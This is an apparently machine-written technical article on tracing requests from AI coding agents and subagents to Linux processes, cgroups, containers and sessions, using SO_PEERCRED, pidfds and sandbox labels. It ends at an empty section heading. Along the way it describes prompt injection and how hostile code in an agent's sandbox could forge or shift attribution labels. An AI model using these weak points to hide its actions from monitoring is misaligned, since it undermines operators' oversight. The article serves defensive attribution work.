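# Tracing requests from AI agents and subagents to the process, workload or session that made them

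## What does it mean to say which agent made a request?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the output through tools. It can read and edit files, run commands, query databases and use network services. Many agents also start subagents, which each do part of the task. When an agent or subagent opens a file or contacts a server, the people responsible for that file or server may want to know which one made the request, so they can decide whether to allow it or work out afterwards what happened.

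Attribution means establishing which process, workload, session or agent caused a request. A workload is running software that administrators identify as a single unit, such as a service, a container or a virtual machine. An agent's own report is not enough to establish the source, because a model can be wrong about its own situation and an attacker can feed it false text. Attribution therefore depends on an enforcement layer that the agents cannot alter. This layer, which may be the core of the operating system or a network gateway, for example, receives the agents' requests and allows, denies or records them.

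One person usually starts a conventional program, and one process does the work. Agents separate these roles. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different.

### From model output to a request

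A language model only produces text. The agent runtime, an ordinary program, calls the model and executes the tool calls it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model over the network. The model returns either an ordinary message, which ends the turn, or a structured request for a tool call, for example to list the contents of a directory. The runtime executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn of the conversation may contain hundreds of tool calls.

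The model itself never opens a file or a connection. Where a request comes from depends on the tool, so tool calls that look much alike in the model's output can produce requests from quite different places. The shell tool in Codex starts a new process on the user's machine. Its web search tool belongs to the model provider's interface, so no local program does the searching. Other tools come from servers that speak the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, and Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox does not cover them.

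A process is a running copy of a program, with its own memory and a number that identifies it while it runs. It normally can't access the disk or the network card directly, so to open a file or a connection it makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out the operation or refuses it. A process can also ask the kernel to start another process, its child, which inherits many of the parent's attributes, including its user account. The kernel is a natural place to look for evidence because it handles these requests regardless of how the program identifies itself.

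*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software engineering tasks. The runtime's memory use stayed at about 185 megabytes. Almost all the fluctuation came from the processes that tool calls started, such as test runs and package installations, which pushed memory up to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes before it fell back. With one of the two models tested, 98.5% of the large memory bursts occurred during tool calls, which took up only 28.5% of the sampled time. Most of an agent's visible effect on a machine comes from short-lived child processes running ordinary programs, such as compilers and test runners, and nothing about these programs identifies them as belonging to an agent.

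Agents often run inside containers. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, which gives them a restricted view of the machine with its own files, process numbers and network. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. One agent may use several containers or virtual machines. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes deployments in which the agent's loop runs in one container and its tools run in others. For web search, a single tool container serves several users' requests at the same time, while coding agents commonly get a separate tool container for each request. When users share a container, its name doesn't identify which user's request caused a given connection.

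### Where a subagent runs

*Subagents*, ClickHouse's documentation for agents on its database platform, gives a typical definition of a subagent as a child agent that handles a self-contained subtask with its own context window (the text the model works from) and its own tools, then returns a compact result. The parent agent receives the result but none of the intermediate steps, so asking it what the subagent did is a poor substitute for a record. The definition doesn't specify where the subagent runs, and there are four common arrangements.

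The lightest kind of subagent is a second conversation with the model inside the same process. The runtime keeps two histories and sends each to the model as needed. Starting the subagent creates no new process, and if both conversations ask for shell commands, the resulting processes have the same parent. Threads, the separate lines of execution that the kernel schedules within a process, may not distinguish the conversations either, because a runtime can interleave many conversations on one thread.

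A subagent can also be a child process, with its own process number and a recorded parent. Heavier designs run it in a separate container or virtual machine, where it has its own network address and possibly its own credentials. Finally, it can be a remote service, in which case the local kernel handles only the connection used to send the task and receive the answer, and the subagent does its work on someone else's machine.

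Product documentation seldom makes these differences obvious. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Claude Code subagent in terms of conversations, with its own context window, instructions and tool access inside a single session. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, and it may span many processes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers a separate, experimental feature in which each "teammate" is a full session. Teammates can run inside the main terminal, which the documentation calls "in-process", or in separate terminal panes. The display setting may therefore determine whether the teammates appear to the kernel as one process or several.

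The number of subagents can be large, too. By default, Claude Code subagents can start others down to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once. Users can change both limits. There is no cap on the total number in a session. A resumed subagent counts toward the limit on running subagents but isn't checked against it, so more than 20 can run at once. An administrator therefore cannot list the subagents beforehand and issue each one an identity by hand.

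Subagents with separate conversations can still share permissions. Codex subagents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. The agent runtime OpenClaw gives each subagent a session key containing a unique identifier, but OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that the runtime looks up credentials by the agent's identifier and always keeps shared credentials available as a fallback. OpenClaw does not yet offer fully isolated credentials for each agent. Two subagents with different names inside the runtime may therefore present the same credential to an outside service.

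### Four answers to "who"

The answer to "Which agent made this request?" can be the software's product name and version, perhaps with a particular model and configuration. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) further distinguishes the model (the trained weights) from the agent (a deployment with a given system prompt and set of tools). Knowing the software is useful when a particular release has a flaw, but it doesn't distinguish between two subagents that run the same program.

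The question can also be about the running instance, meaning this process or container, on this host, at this moment. Otsuka and colleagues call this workload identity and point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. They also note that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", so it can show that a request came from a known process but not what that process will do next. People working on standards still disagree about whether an agent's credential should name the software or the instance.

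Someone reviewing an incident often wants to identify the session instead, meaning the run of work to which the request belonged. Knowing the instance is not enough to identify the session. Sharma and Shah (2026) note in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that a process may restart or move to another machine while the agent's identity persists, and that the process abstraction does not represent intent or the context of a delegation. One process can also hold several sessions.

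The remaining answer is the person or agent on whose authority the request was made. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent hands part of the work to a subagent, and the subagent calls a service. The recorded sequence from the user through the agent to its subagents is the delegation chain. Many organisations record little of it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that a service accepts as proof of access). A shared key identifies at most the group of users and programs that hold it.

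These four answers can all be correct for the same request and still be largely unrelated. For example, a log entry that records "Claude Code" does not conflict with one that records "container 7", but neither implies the other. Much confusion about agent identity comes from treating evidence for one answer as evidence for another.

### Attribution, authentication and authorization

Attribution means identifying what caused a request. Authentication means checking the identity a caller claims, usually with a password, key or signed token. Authorization means deciding whether an action is allowed. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication is necessary but insufficient, because an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

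Identifying which agent made a request is different from authenticating the request or establishing that the user wanted it. If two subagents share a token, a service can authenticate every request correctly and still be unable to tell which subagent sent it. A kernel log may show exactly which process opened a connection, even if nobody presented a credential over that connection. A request may also be attributed to the right agent even though the user never wanted it made.

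Prompt injection is the main reason for the last case. An agent reads an email or a web page that contains an attacker's instructions, and follows them. The agent did make the resulting request, and its credential is genuine. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. They therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and of where the content that prompted the action came from. Finding the calling process adds to the record of authority and leads an investigator to the agent, but the author of the malicious email appears only in the record of content.

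### Two tests for an attribution mechanism

The first thing to check about any attribution mechanism is its granularity, the smallest unit it can distinguish. A gateway that identifies callers by network address may be able to distinguish containers but nothing inside them. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with managing memory, because a limit on a whole container cannot treat a Git operation, which adds about 13.5 megabytes on average, differently from a test run, which may add more than 500. They addressed this by aligning the kernel's groups of processes (cgroups) with individual tool calls. Similarly, an attribution mechanism that works at the container level can trace a request only to a container, however reliable the mechanism is.

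The other test is the strongest adversary against whom the answer still holds. Four levels cover the cases that matter for agents.

| Adversary | What it can do | What it puts in doubt |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cooperative agent | Makes mistakes, but does not try to disguise itself | Little, apart from errors and missing labels |
| Misled agent, or hostile code without extra privilege | Runs any program and sends any data that its account and sandbox permit | Names and labels that callers supply about themselves |
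| Administrator-level intruder on the host | Controls the processes on the machine and can interfere with its kernel | Process records, local logs and keys that the machine's software can read |
| Hostile host operator | Controls the physical machine and the software beneath its virtual machines | Any evidence from the host, and from virtual machines on it unless hardware protects them |

A misled agent belongs with hostile code because, once it has a tool for running commands, text from an attacker can lead it to write and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The agent may have no hostile aim, but it can do the same things hostile code can. For the same reason, Sharma and Shah place the model outside the trusted part of the system and treat its output as a proposal that must pass fixed checks before it has any effect.

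A mechanism can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Claude Code lets developers attach hooks, which are functions that the runtime calls at set points, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, every hook input includes a session identifier, and calls from inside a subagent also include that subagent's identifier and type. These labels can distinguish two conversations that share a process, which the kernel cannot do. But the runtime writes the labels, so if hostile code can alter the runtime or its records, they no longer reliably distinguish subagents, even if the kernel's record of the process remains sound.

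### A coding agent with two subagents

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent's runtime is a single process in a container. The main agent starts subagent A, a second conversation inside the runtime's process, to read the project's documentation. The main agent then starts subagent B, a child process of the runtime, to work on the repair. B runs a script that sends a request to a code repository on another machine, and the request must pass through a gateway outside the container.

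The evidence is spread across several systems. The repository receives a request with a credential attached, and if the credential is the developer's own token, it shows only her name. The gateway receives a connection from the container's address. The host's kernel can link that connection to the script's process and, if the record of parent processes is still intact, link the script to B. The runtime records starting A and B and the task it gave each of them, but it may have no record of the network request because the script made its system calls directly.

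Small changes to the story alter this evidence or what it means. If A had asked for the same command, the script's parent would have been the runtime's process, as it would for a command from the main agent. If A had written the script into a shared folder and B had run it, the process record would still lead to B. B may also have been following an instruction in the project's files when it ran the script. The gateway's operator has to decide whether the request came from the main agent, A, B or some other program in the container, and what evidence would be enough to say so.

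## How can a local service tell which process is calling?

A service that runs on the same machine as its callers can ask the kernel which process is calling. On Linux it can do this through a Unix domain socket, which works much like a network connection but only joins processes on one machine. Databases, credential stores and logging services listen on such sockets, and a gateway for agents can do the same. A socket usually appears as a file in the file system, and a process needs write permission on that file to connect, according to Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026). File permissions can therefore keep out other user accounts, but they can't distinguish between two subagents that run under the same account, as subagents often do.

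### What the kernel records about a connection

Once a caller has connected, the service can read the socket option SO_PEERCRED to get the process ID (PID), user ID and group ID of the process at the other end. The kernel takes these from its own records when the caller makes the connect() system call, rather than from anything the caller sends. They stay the same for the life of the connection, even if the process later switches to another user account.

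A caller can check the service in the same way, but the information it gets about the service's process is from when that process called listen(), the system call that opens a socket to incoming connections. A service may change its user or group between calling listen() and receiving a connection, so Tikhonov (2023) proposed adding this to the manual, which now includes it.

The BSD operating systems have a similar function, getpeereid(), which returns only the user and the group. According to Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the result is reliable because a process can influence it only by making the connect() or listen() call under different credentials. The same reasoning applies to the three numbers from SO_PEERCRED. A misled agent can run any program and send any text without changing them, but an intruder who controls the kernel can falsify them.

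SO_PEERCRED works only on Unix domain sockets. A service that listens on a network port cannot use it to identify the calling process, even if only programs on the same machine can reach the port.

### Credentials on single messages

Linux can also attach the sender's credentials to each message. When the service turns on the SO_PASSCRED option, every message arrives with an SCM_CREDENTIALS record containing the sender's process, user and group IDs. The sender may fill in these values itself, but the kernel checks them. An ordinary process must give its own process ID and a user ID and group ID that it holds. If the sender gives no values, the kernel fills them in.

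Privileged senders are exempt from some of these checks. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege, can give the number of any existing process in place of its own. If an agent's container runs with that privilege, the process number in its messages is no more reliable than the agent's own claim.

The two methods also differ in timing. In a 2014 discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Florian Weimer noted that the kernel captures message credentials when a message is sent, but captures SO_PEERCRED credentials when the process creates the socket. One reason for the earlier capture, he wrote, is that privileged programs assume they can safely write to their error output. If an unprivileged process has connected that output to a service's socket, a routine error message arrives with the privileged program's credentials, and the service can mistake it for a request.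 Lutomirski (2014), in *Linux peer_cred Mischmasch*, agreed with Weimer, considered both interfaces flawed and called the message version "terminally broken".

His objection is strongest where a service grants permissions based on who sent a message. The message record still has some value for attribution because it identifies the process that sent the data, but it can't establish that the process meant the data as a request.

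### When a process number changes hands

The process number is the most useful of the three numbers for telling agents apart, and also the least stable, because the kernel reuses it. A service can end up with the wrong process in four steps:

1. Process 4182 connects, and the service reads 4182 from SO_PEERCRED.
2. The process exits and its parent collects the exit status, which programmers call reaping. The kernel is now free to reuse the number, even though the service still has the connection open.
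3. The kernel starts an unrelated process and gives it the number 4182.
4. The service looks up 4182 in /proc, the directory where the kernel publishes details of running processes, and reads the program name, parent and container of a stranger.

The service may then refuse a legitimate request, allow one that it should have refused, or write a false entry in its log.

How soon Linux reuses a process number depends on the size of the range. Linux assigns process numbers in rising order and, after reaching the maximum, returns to the lowest free one, as Red Hat's *What are the possible effects of setting the pid.max value too high* describes. The kernel's default limit is 32,768, but on many current systems systemd, which starts and supervises services, raises it to 4,194,304, the highest value the kernel allows. On a machine that starts 1,000 processes a second, the smaller range lasts about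 33 seconds and the larger one about 70 minutes. According to Kerrisk's *proc.5*, threads count towards the same limit, so a program with many threads uses up the range faster.

A service that looks up a process number within a millisecond will rarely find that a different process has taken the number by chance. But starting processes requires no special privilege, as Boccassi pointed out in the 2024 conference talk *PID FDs*, so hostile code can cycle through the numbers as fast as the machine and its limits permit. The delay can also be much longer. An investigator who finds only a process number in yesterday's log cannot use it to look up the process, and on a machine where agents compile and test software all day, several other processes may have used that number since.

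Programmers have tried to make the process ID unique by pairing it with the process's start time. Polkit, a Linux component that decides whether an ordinary program may ask a privileged service to do something, relied on this pair. Walters (2019), in *backend*, a correction to polkit, acknowledged that the pair "is not enough to be unique". Two processes could match because the kernel does not create a process in one indivisible step. According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2019-6133 log*, polkit could therefore cache an authorization improperly, letting one process use permission given to another.

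Walters's fix also compares the user IDs of the two processes. This stops one user from taking over another user's authorization, but it adds no protection between two subagents running under the same account.

### A handle for one process

Programs use file descriptors to refer to open files and sockets. Linux 5.3 introduced the pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one particular process. If that process exits, the pidfd never refers to another, even if a new process immediately receives the same process ID (*PID FDs*, Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024).

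This did not yet remove the race for services, because pidfd_open(), the system call that creates a pidfd, takes a process number. A parent can normally use it safely on its own child, because the kernel does not reuse the child's number until the parent has reaped the child. Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)* lists the exceptions, such as a parent that has told the kernel to discard exit statuses. A service is not the parent of its callers, so a caller's number may already belong to another process by the time the service passes it to pidfd_open(). In that case, the service gets a stable handle on the wrong process.

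Linux 6.5 closed this gap with two additions. *Add SCM_PIDFD and SO_PEERPIDFD* (Mikhalitsyn, 2023) presents them as direct counterparts of the older interfaces. SO_PEERPIDFD gives the service a pidfd for the process at the other end of the connection, whereas SO_PEERCRED gives a PID. SCM_PIDFD provides a pidfd for the sender of a message. In both cases the kernel creates the pidfd from its own record of the process, so the service never has to look up the process by PID.

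The service may still need details from /proc, which lists processes by number. Boccassi described a way to avoid reading another process's details by mistake. The service gets the pidfd's current process number from the kernel, reads the directory for that number, and then gets the number again. If the number is the same, the process still existed after the read, so no other process can have held that number in the meantime. If the process has gone, the kernel returns −1 and the service discards what it read. Newer kernels also have a query, PIDFD_GET_INFO, that returns some of these details directly from the pidfd.

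### Why the developers wanted the kernel to supply it

Eric Dumazet, who was reviewing the networking code, objected to the additions. He pointed out that a caller could already create a pidfd for itself and send it to the service over the socket. The new feature would also add another test to a heavily used part of the kernel.

Mikhalitsyn replied that the service would then have to trust whichever pidfd the caller sent. The service could verify the pidfd by also requesting message credentials and comparing the two process numbers, but every service would have to do this correctly. This matters considerably for agents because a misled agent could run code that sends a pidfd for another process, and a service that skipped the comparison would attribute the request to that process.

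Brauner (2023), in *scm*, the mailing-list thread about the change, wrote that with plain process numbers the race "isn't fully fixable" and that services could only apply mitigations. He was also concerned that every program that uses polkit would have had to create and send a pidfd, because each polkit message stands on its own. Poettering (2023) added there that services on D-Bus, the message bus that many Linux programs use to call one another, would need an extra argument on practically every method. With SO_PEERPIDFD, only the receiving side has to change. Poettering also argued that the change exposed nothing new, because the kernel already identified the same process to receivers by number.

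A service can therefore identify older programs without attribution support by requesting the pidfd. This suits agents well, because nobody will rewrite the ordinary programs that their tool calls run.

### D-Bus and polkit

On D-Bus, programs connect to a central process, the bus, which relays their messages. A service that inspects its own socket can therefore identify only the bus. To identify the caller, it has to query the bus, which replies with information the kernel recorded about the caller's connection.

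Recent versions of the bus include a pidfd, named ProcessFD, in that answer. The *D-Bus Specification* describes it as safer than the process number because it can't be recycled. Boccassi, who made the change in D-Bus's reference implementation, had the bus return a pidfd only if it came from SO_PEERPIDFD. On an older kernel the bus can still make a pidfd from the process number for its own use, but it does not pass that one on, since it may already refer to the wrong process. Leaving it out is better because the receiver cannot tell how the bus obtained a pidfd.

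Polkit began using these handles in version 124. According to Boccassi's talk, polkit could previously authenticate callers safely only over D-Bus, and the change made it safe over other local sockets too. Version 124 can also base a rule on the caller's systemd service, which is a larger unit than the process.

### Callers that have already exited

A command-line client may send a log message and exit before the logging service reads it. The SO_PEERPIDFD socket option originally returned an error in this case, because the kernel did not create a pidfd for a process that its parent had already reaped. If the process exited just after the service made the request, the service received a pidfd for a process that no longer existed. Programs had to handle both outcomes, even though both meant that the process was gone.

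Brauner's *Merge patch series "net, pidfs"* describes a 2025 series of changes that removed the difference for Unix domain sockets. When the kernel records a connection's credentials, it now also reserves a place for information about the process's exit and keeps that place until the socket closes. The service can therefore obtain a pidfd at any time during the connection. The Linux kernel's *af_unix* change extended this to the senders of individual messages.

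A service can learn less from a pidfd once the process has exited. Since Linux 6.15, it can still read the exit status and the ID of the process's cgroup, the group the kernel uses to apply resource limits, according to Brauner (2025) in *Add getsockopt(SO_PEERCGROUPID)*. The cgroup may be enough to find the sandbox. The program name and parent are no longer in /proc, so a service that needs them must read them before the caller exits. Brauner also noted that the query works only if the process is in the service's own PID namespace (its view of process numbers) or one nested inside it. A gateway on the host can therefore usually query a process in a container, but a gateway in a neighbouring container usually can't.

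The kernel interface that notifies monitoring programs when a process opens or changes a file did not report a pidfd for a process that had already exited. In June 2026, *fanotify* (AnonymeMeow, 2026) proposed that it do so, as sockets already do.

### The connection and the request

SO_PEERPIDFD reliably identifies the process that opened a connection. An administrator usually wants to know who caused a particular request on that connection. This can be a different process, because a socket can pass to another process or stay open after the one that opened it exits.

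A child process inherits its parent's open sockets unless the parent prevents it. A process can also send an open socket to another process in an SCM_RIGHTS message, which carries file descriptors. According to Linux man-pages, the receiver gets a reference to the same open socket. A process with enough permission over another can copy a socket out of it with the pidfd_getfd() system call. In all these cases, SO_PEERCRED and SO_PEERPIDFD still identify the process that made the original connection. Similarly, if a runtime creates a pair of connected sockets before it starts a subagent, then keeps one end and gives the subagent the other, the kernel reports the runtime as the peer at both ends.

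The record attached to each message identifies the process that sent it, so it helps if the socket has moved to another process. It doesn't help if one process sends on behalf of several agents. A runtime may open a single connection to a local service and reuse it for every conversation it manages, which is a normal way to avoid reconnecting. All the requests then come from the same process over the same connection, so the service can't tell them apart by process number or pidfd, whether it reads these per connection or per message.

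A service can reduce the problem by requiring each process to open its own connection and by requesting the sender's pidfd with every message. If the sender differs from the process that connected, the socket has been shared or passed on. This check won't detect a helper process that forwards other processes' requests under its own identity.

### The two subagents

In the earlier example, subagent A shares the runtime's process, while subagent B is a child process that runs a script. Suppose the gateway runs on the host and listens on a Unix domain socket that the administrator has made available inside the container. The information the gateway receives about the caller depends on how the request reaches it.

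| How the request reaches the gateway | Process recorded for the connection | Process recorded for the message |
| :- | :- | :- |
| B's script opens its own connection | The script | The script |
| B's script uses a connection inherited from the runtime | The runtime | The script |
| B hands the request to the runtime, which sends it | The runtime | The runtime |
| A asks for a shell command, which opens its own connection | The command, a child of the runtime | The command, a child of the runtime |
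| A uses a tool built into the runtime | The runtime | The runtime |

If the script opens its own connection, the gateway receives a pidfd for the script and can look up its parent while the script waits for a reply. The parent is B's process, which has a different process ID from the runtime, so the gateway can tell B from the agent that started it. Hostile code in the container cannot change this by sending a different name. The name "subagent B" comes from the runtime's record of what it started, not from the kernel.

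The gateway finds the same record for subagent A as for the main agent, whether A uses a built-in tool or a shell command. Running A in its own thread would not help, because the kernel code in Brauner's patch series records the whole process, whichever thread made the connection. Only the runtime's labels can distinguish A's requests from the main agent's.

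## How is a process tied to a container, sandbox or session?

A pidfd identifies one process, but a coding agent may start hundreds of processes in a single session, most of which last only a few seconds. Service operators usually want rules and log entries for the session, or for the sandbox around it (any arrangement that limits what a group of processes can reach). Linux has no single kernel object that represents a container. Container software builds a container from separate kernel features, mainly control groups and namespaces, and each gives different information about where a process belongs.

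### Control groups

The kernel arranges processes in a tree of control groups, or cgroups, which administrators mostly use to limit memory and processor time. The tree appears as a set of directories, and creating a directory creates a cgroup. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference text on the current version, states that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in the cgroup of the process that created it.

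A cgroup is useful as a label because child processes inherit it. If a launcher puts an agent's runtime in a cgroup called session-17, every compiler and test runner that the runtime starts is also in session-17, as are any processes they start, without any changes to those programs. When a parent process exits before its child, the kernel gives the child a new parent, which breaks the record of ancestry, but the child stays in the same cgroup. A process number, by contrast, identifies only one process, and the kernel can reuse it after the process exits.

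Cgroup names can be reused too, since a launcher can delete an empty cgroup and later create another with the same name. The kernel gives each cgroup a numeric ID that it doesn't reuse until the machine restarts, so the ID is safer to log than the name.

A program can also move a process to another cgroup by writing the process's ID to the cgroup.procs file in the target directory. According to Heo, an ordinary user needs write access to that file and to the cgroup.procs file in the closest cgroup that contains both the source and the destination. If an administrator gives a user two separate branches of the tree, the user can move processes within each branch but not between them, because the cgroup above both still belongs to the administrator.

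If the administrator gives the agent's account control of session-17, hostile code running under that account can move itself between the cgroups of two subagents inside session-17, but it can't move into session-18. These permission checks don't apply to the host's root user, so a container that runs as root on the host and can write to the whole cgroup tree can choose its own label.

Moving a process to another cgroup doesn't move its existing children. A launcher that starts the runtime and then moves it can therefore miss processes that the runtime has already created. The launcher also identifies the runtime by process ID, so it can move the wrong process if the runtime has just exited and its ID has been reused. A parent can avoid both problems by asking the kernel to create the child directly in the right cgroup.

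Systemd already gives each login session a cgroup, according to UAPI Group's *Kernel Features*, a list of kernel changes that Linux system developers want. The cgroup's path typically identifies the user and the session, for example user-3267.slice/session-2.scope. However, one login session can include several agent sessions. If a developer runs three agents from one terminal, all three are in the same cgroup unless something creates smaller ones.

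### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system, such as process numbers, mounted files, user IDs or the network. The kernel lists a process's namespaces under /proc, each with a number. If two processes have the same network namespace number, they share that namespace.

That comparison shows which view a process has, which often but not always identifies its container. The containers in a Kubernetes pod, a group that Kubernetes runs together, normally share a network namespace but have separate file systems. A sufficiently privileged process can join an existing namespace, as administrators do when they open a shell inside a running container. Two subagents in one container usually share every namespace.

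The UAPI Group thinks the process ID (PID) namespace is probably the main type of namespace that marks a container. The kernel now guarantees a fixed number for the host's PID namespace, so a program can reliably check whether it is running in a different one, but this check doesn't identify which container it is in.

User namespaces map user IDs inside a container to different IDs on the host. A service on the host can read the caller's user ID with SO_PEERCRED and identify the container from it, but only if the container manager gives each container a range of host IDs that doesn't overlap with any other container's. This method doesn't need a process ID, and an unprivileged process cannot change the range it was given, but the method does not distinguish between subagents that share a container.

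### The 2014 dispute over cgroups as identity

*We need a get_peer_cgroup syscall to get container information from calling process* (Walsh, 2014), a request to the Fedora Linux project, describes a problem with SSSD, a service that looks up user accounts. An administrator might want SSSD to give different answers to different Docker containers on the same host. SSSD could look up the caller's cgroup by process number, but that number could be reused by another process before the lookup.

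Vivek Goyal raised a different problem, that a process could open a connection in one container and pass it to a process in another, and the service would attribute the later requests to the first container. Simo Sorce, who worked on SSSD, answered that no interface could prevent this. A process entitled to one company's data can always fetch it and hand it to a competitor's process, so SSSD only needed to identify who had opened the connection. His answer is reasonable for deciding what data to release, but it leaves a gap in attribution, because the person reading the log wants to know who sent the request.

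Goyal then wrote a kernel patch for an option named SO_PEERCGROUP, which would report the caller's cgroup as it was when the connection began. Corbet (2014), in *SO_PEERCGROUP*, reported that the main critic was Andy Lutomirski, who called cgroups "a nasty interface" and did not want knowledge of them to spread to ordinary programs. Lutomirski (2014), in *net*, the mailing-list thread on the patch, suggested three other ways to identify the container:

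- Put each container in a user namespace and use the caller's user ID.
- Look up the caller's namespaces in /proc.
- Identify the container by the socket through which it connects, since somebody has to place that socket inside the container anyway.

Each approach drew objections. Some developers did not yet trust user namespaces, and Sorce could not make Docker adopt them. Looking up namespaces in /proc brought back the race over process numbers. Developers found separate sockets inelegant, although Corbet noted that nobody said they wouldn't work.

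In the comments below Corbet's article, Lutomirski wrote that belonging to a cgroup "is simply not valid as a credential", because a cgroup does not stop outside processes from interfering with the ones inside it. An outside process with the right permissions can attach to one inside as a debugger and make it send requests. The cgroup label would still be correct for the process that sent the request, but a process outside the cgroup would have caused it to do so. If the code may be hostile, a cgroup therefore reliably identifies a sandbox only when something else, such as separate user accounts or namespaces, keeps the sandboxes apart.

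The patch was not merged, and Fedora closed the request in November 2015 for lack of information.

### SO_PEERCGROUPID and what the kernel has now

Mikhalitsyn, who had written the pidfd options for sockets, returned to the idea in March 2025. He proposed a socket option, SO_PEERCGROUPID, that would have reported the numeric ID of the caller's cgroup, and credited Brauner, Poettering and Boccassi with helping to develop it. The option needed no new record because the kernel already stored a cgroup with each socket.

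Kuniyuki Iwashima asked why Mikhalitsyn also wanted to publish the IDs in /proc, which he called "yet another racy interface". He suggested adding them to the kernel's existing diagnostic interface for sockets, where administrators' tools could read them. Brauner replied that a pidfd does not reserve its process's number because a program could otherwise use up all the numbers by keeping pidfds open.

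Michal Koutný raised the most serious objection for attribution, in the same thread as Brauner's replies. A socket stores the cgroup in which a process created it. If that process passes the socket to another cgroup, the service gets the creator's cgroup, when it probably needs the sender's. Koutný also warned that a short-lived program may run in a short-lived cgroup, which may no longer exist when the service looks it up. The service then can't turn the cgroup's number into a name.

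Brauner was fine with the patch but pointed out that services could do without it once they could get a pidfd for a caller that had already exited, which they now can. The UAPI Group's to-do list still includes a message that carries the sender's cgroup directly and a way to move a process into a cgroup by pidfd instead of by PID.

| Interface | Which cgroup it reports | Status |
| :- | :- | :- |
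| SO_PEERCGROUP | The caller's cgroup when it connected | Proposed in 2014 |
| SO_PEERCGROUPID | The cgroup where the caller's socket was created | Proposed in 2025 |
| Query through a pidfd | The process's current cgroup, or its last one if it has exited | In the kernel |
| SCM_CGROUPID | The cgroup of each message's sender | On the wish list |
| Diagnostic and kernel-program lookups for network sockets | The cgroup where the socket was created | In the kernel |

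A service can currently find a sender's cgroup by requesting the sender's pidfd with each message and then querying the pidfd. The query returns the cgroup at the time of the query, so if the process has changed cgroups since sending the message, the service gets the new one.

### A socket for each sandbox

A service still has to connect a cgroup or process to something meaningful, such as an application or an agent session. *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD*, Wick's post about sandboxed desktop applications, identifies this as the main difficulty. Flatpak, which packages such applications, describes the application in a file that sandboxed processes can't change. Snap, a rival system, needs a quite different lookup, and Wick believed that Firejail, another sandboxing tool, had practically none. A service that relied on pidfds would need separate code for every sandbox system, including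 ones its developers had never heard of.

Desktop developers therefore preferred to give each application its own socket. Before starting an application, Flatpak creates a new socket for the service and labels it with the name of the sandbox system, the application's ID and the ID of the running instance. It makes that socket available inside the sandbox and hides the ordinary one, so every request through the new socket belongs to that instance. Wayland, the protocol Linux programs use to draw on the screen, already had an extension for this, while the D-Bus equivalent was still under discussion when Wick wrote.

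With this design, the service doesn't need to look up the caller, so it doesn't matter whether the caller has exited, which process-number namespace it is in, or whether the operating system is Linux. Unprivileged hostile code can't change the label by sending text through its socket, as long as it can't reach another sandbox's socket or the ordinary one.

The services and the launcher do most of the extra work. Every service must accept new sockets with descriptions attached, and the launcher must set up these sockets for each sandbox. Giving 20 subagents separate sockets to five services would require 100 sockets. The launcher must also keep the subagents' file systems apart, since two subagents that can open each other's sockets can use each other's labels. If a process passes an open connection out of its sandbox, later requests over that connection still carry the original label.

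### A label on the cgroup

By October 2025 Wick had changed his mind. Wick, in *SO_PEERPIDFD Gets More Useful*, proposed storing the description on the cgroup itself as an extended attribute, a small named piece of data attached to a file or directory. The idea was not new. In 2011 a commenter, mezcalero (2011), in *A Plumber's Wish List for Linux*, had asked for such attributes on cgroups so that systemd could attach information to services. Under Wick's proposal, the sandbox software creates a cgroup for each instance and writes the description there. The service then follows the same steps for every sandbox system:

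1. Accept the connection and get a pidfd for the caller.
2. Get the caller's cgroup through the pidfd.
3. Read the description from the cgroup's attributes.

Wick thought this could replace the separate sockets. The launcher would set up one cgroup per sandbox, however many services there are, and a service would need only one lookup method. He was proposing a change to Flatpak and similar systems, so every launcher would still have to adopt it and agree on the attribute names.

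This design depends more on permissions. Delegating a cgroup to an ordinary user gives that user write access to its directory, which is also enough to change this kind of attribute. If a launcher delegates a sandbox's own cgroup to the code inside it, that code may be able to rewrite the cgroup's description. The launcher can prevent this by putting the description on a cgroup above the delegated one, or by keeping the cgroup tree read-only inside the sandbox. The description can change while a process is running, which Wick counts as an advantage. This is awkward for a log, because someone who looks up the description later may not find the one that applied when the request arrived.

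Koutný's warning also applies here. After the caller exits, its pidfd still gives the cgroup ID, but the description is lost if the launcher has deleted the cgroup. An agent launcher should therefore keep its own record of which session each cgroup ID belonged to.

Separate sockets are easier to get right when there are a few long-lived sandboxes and one gateway. Cgroup labels work better on a machine with many short-lived subagents and several services, provided that the launcher runs outside the sandboxes and the code inside them can't write to the cgroup tree.

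### Landlock domains

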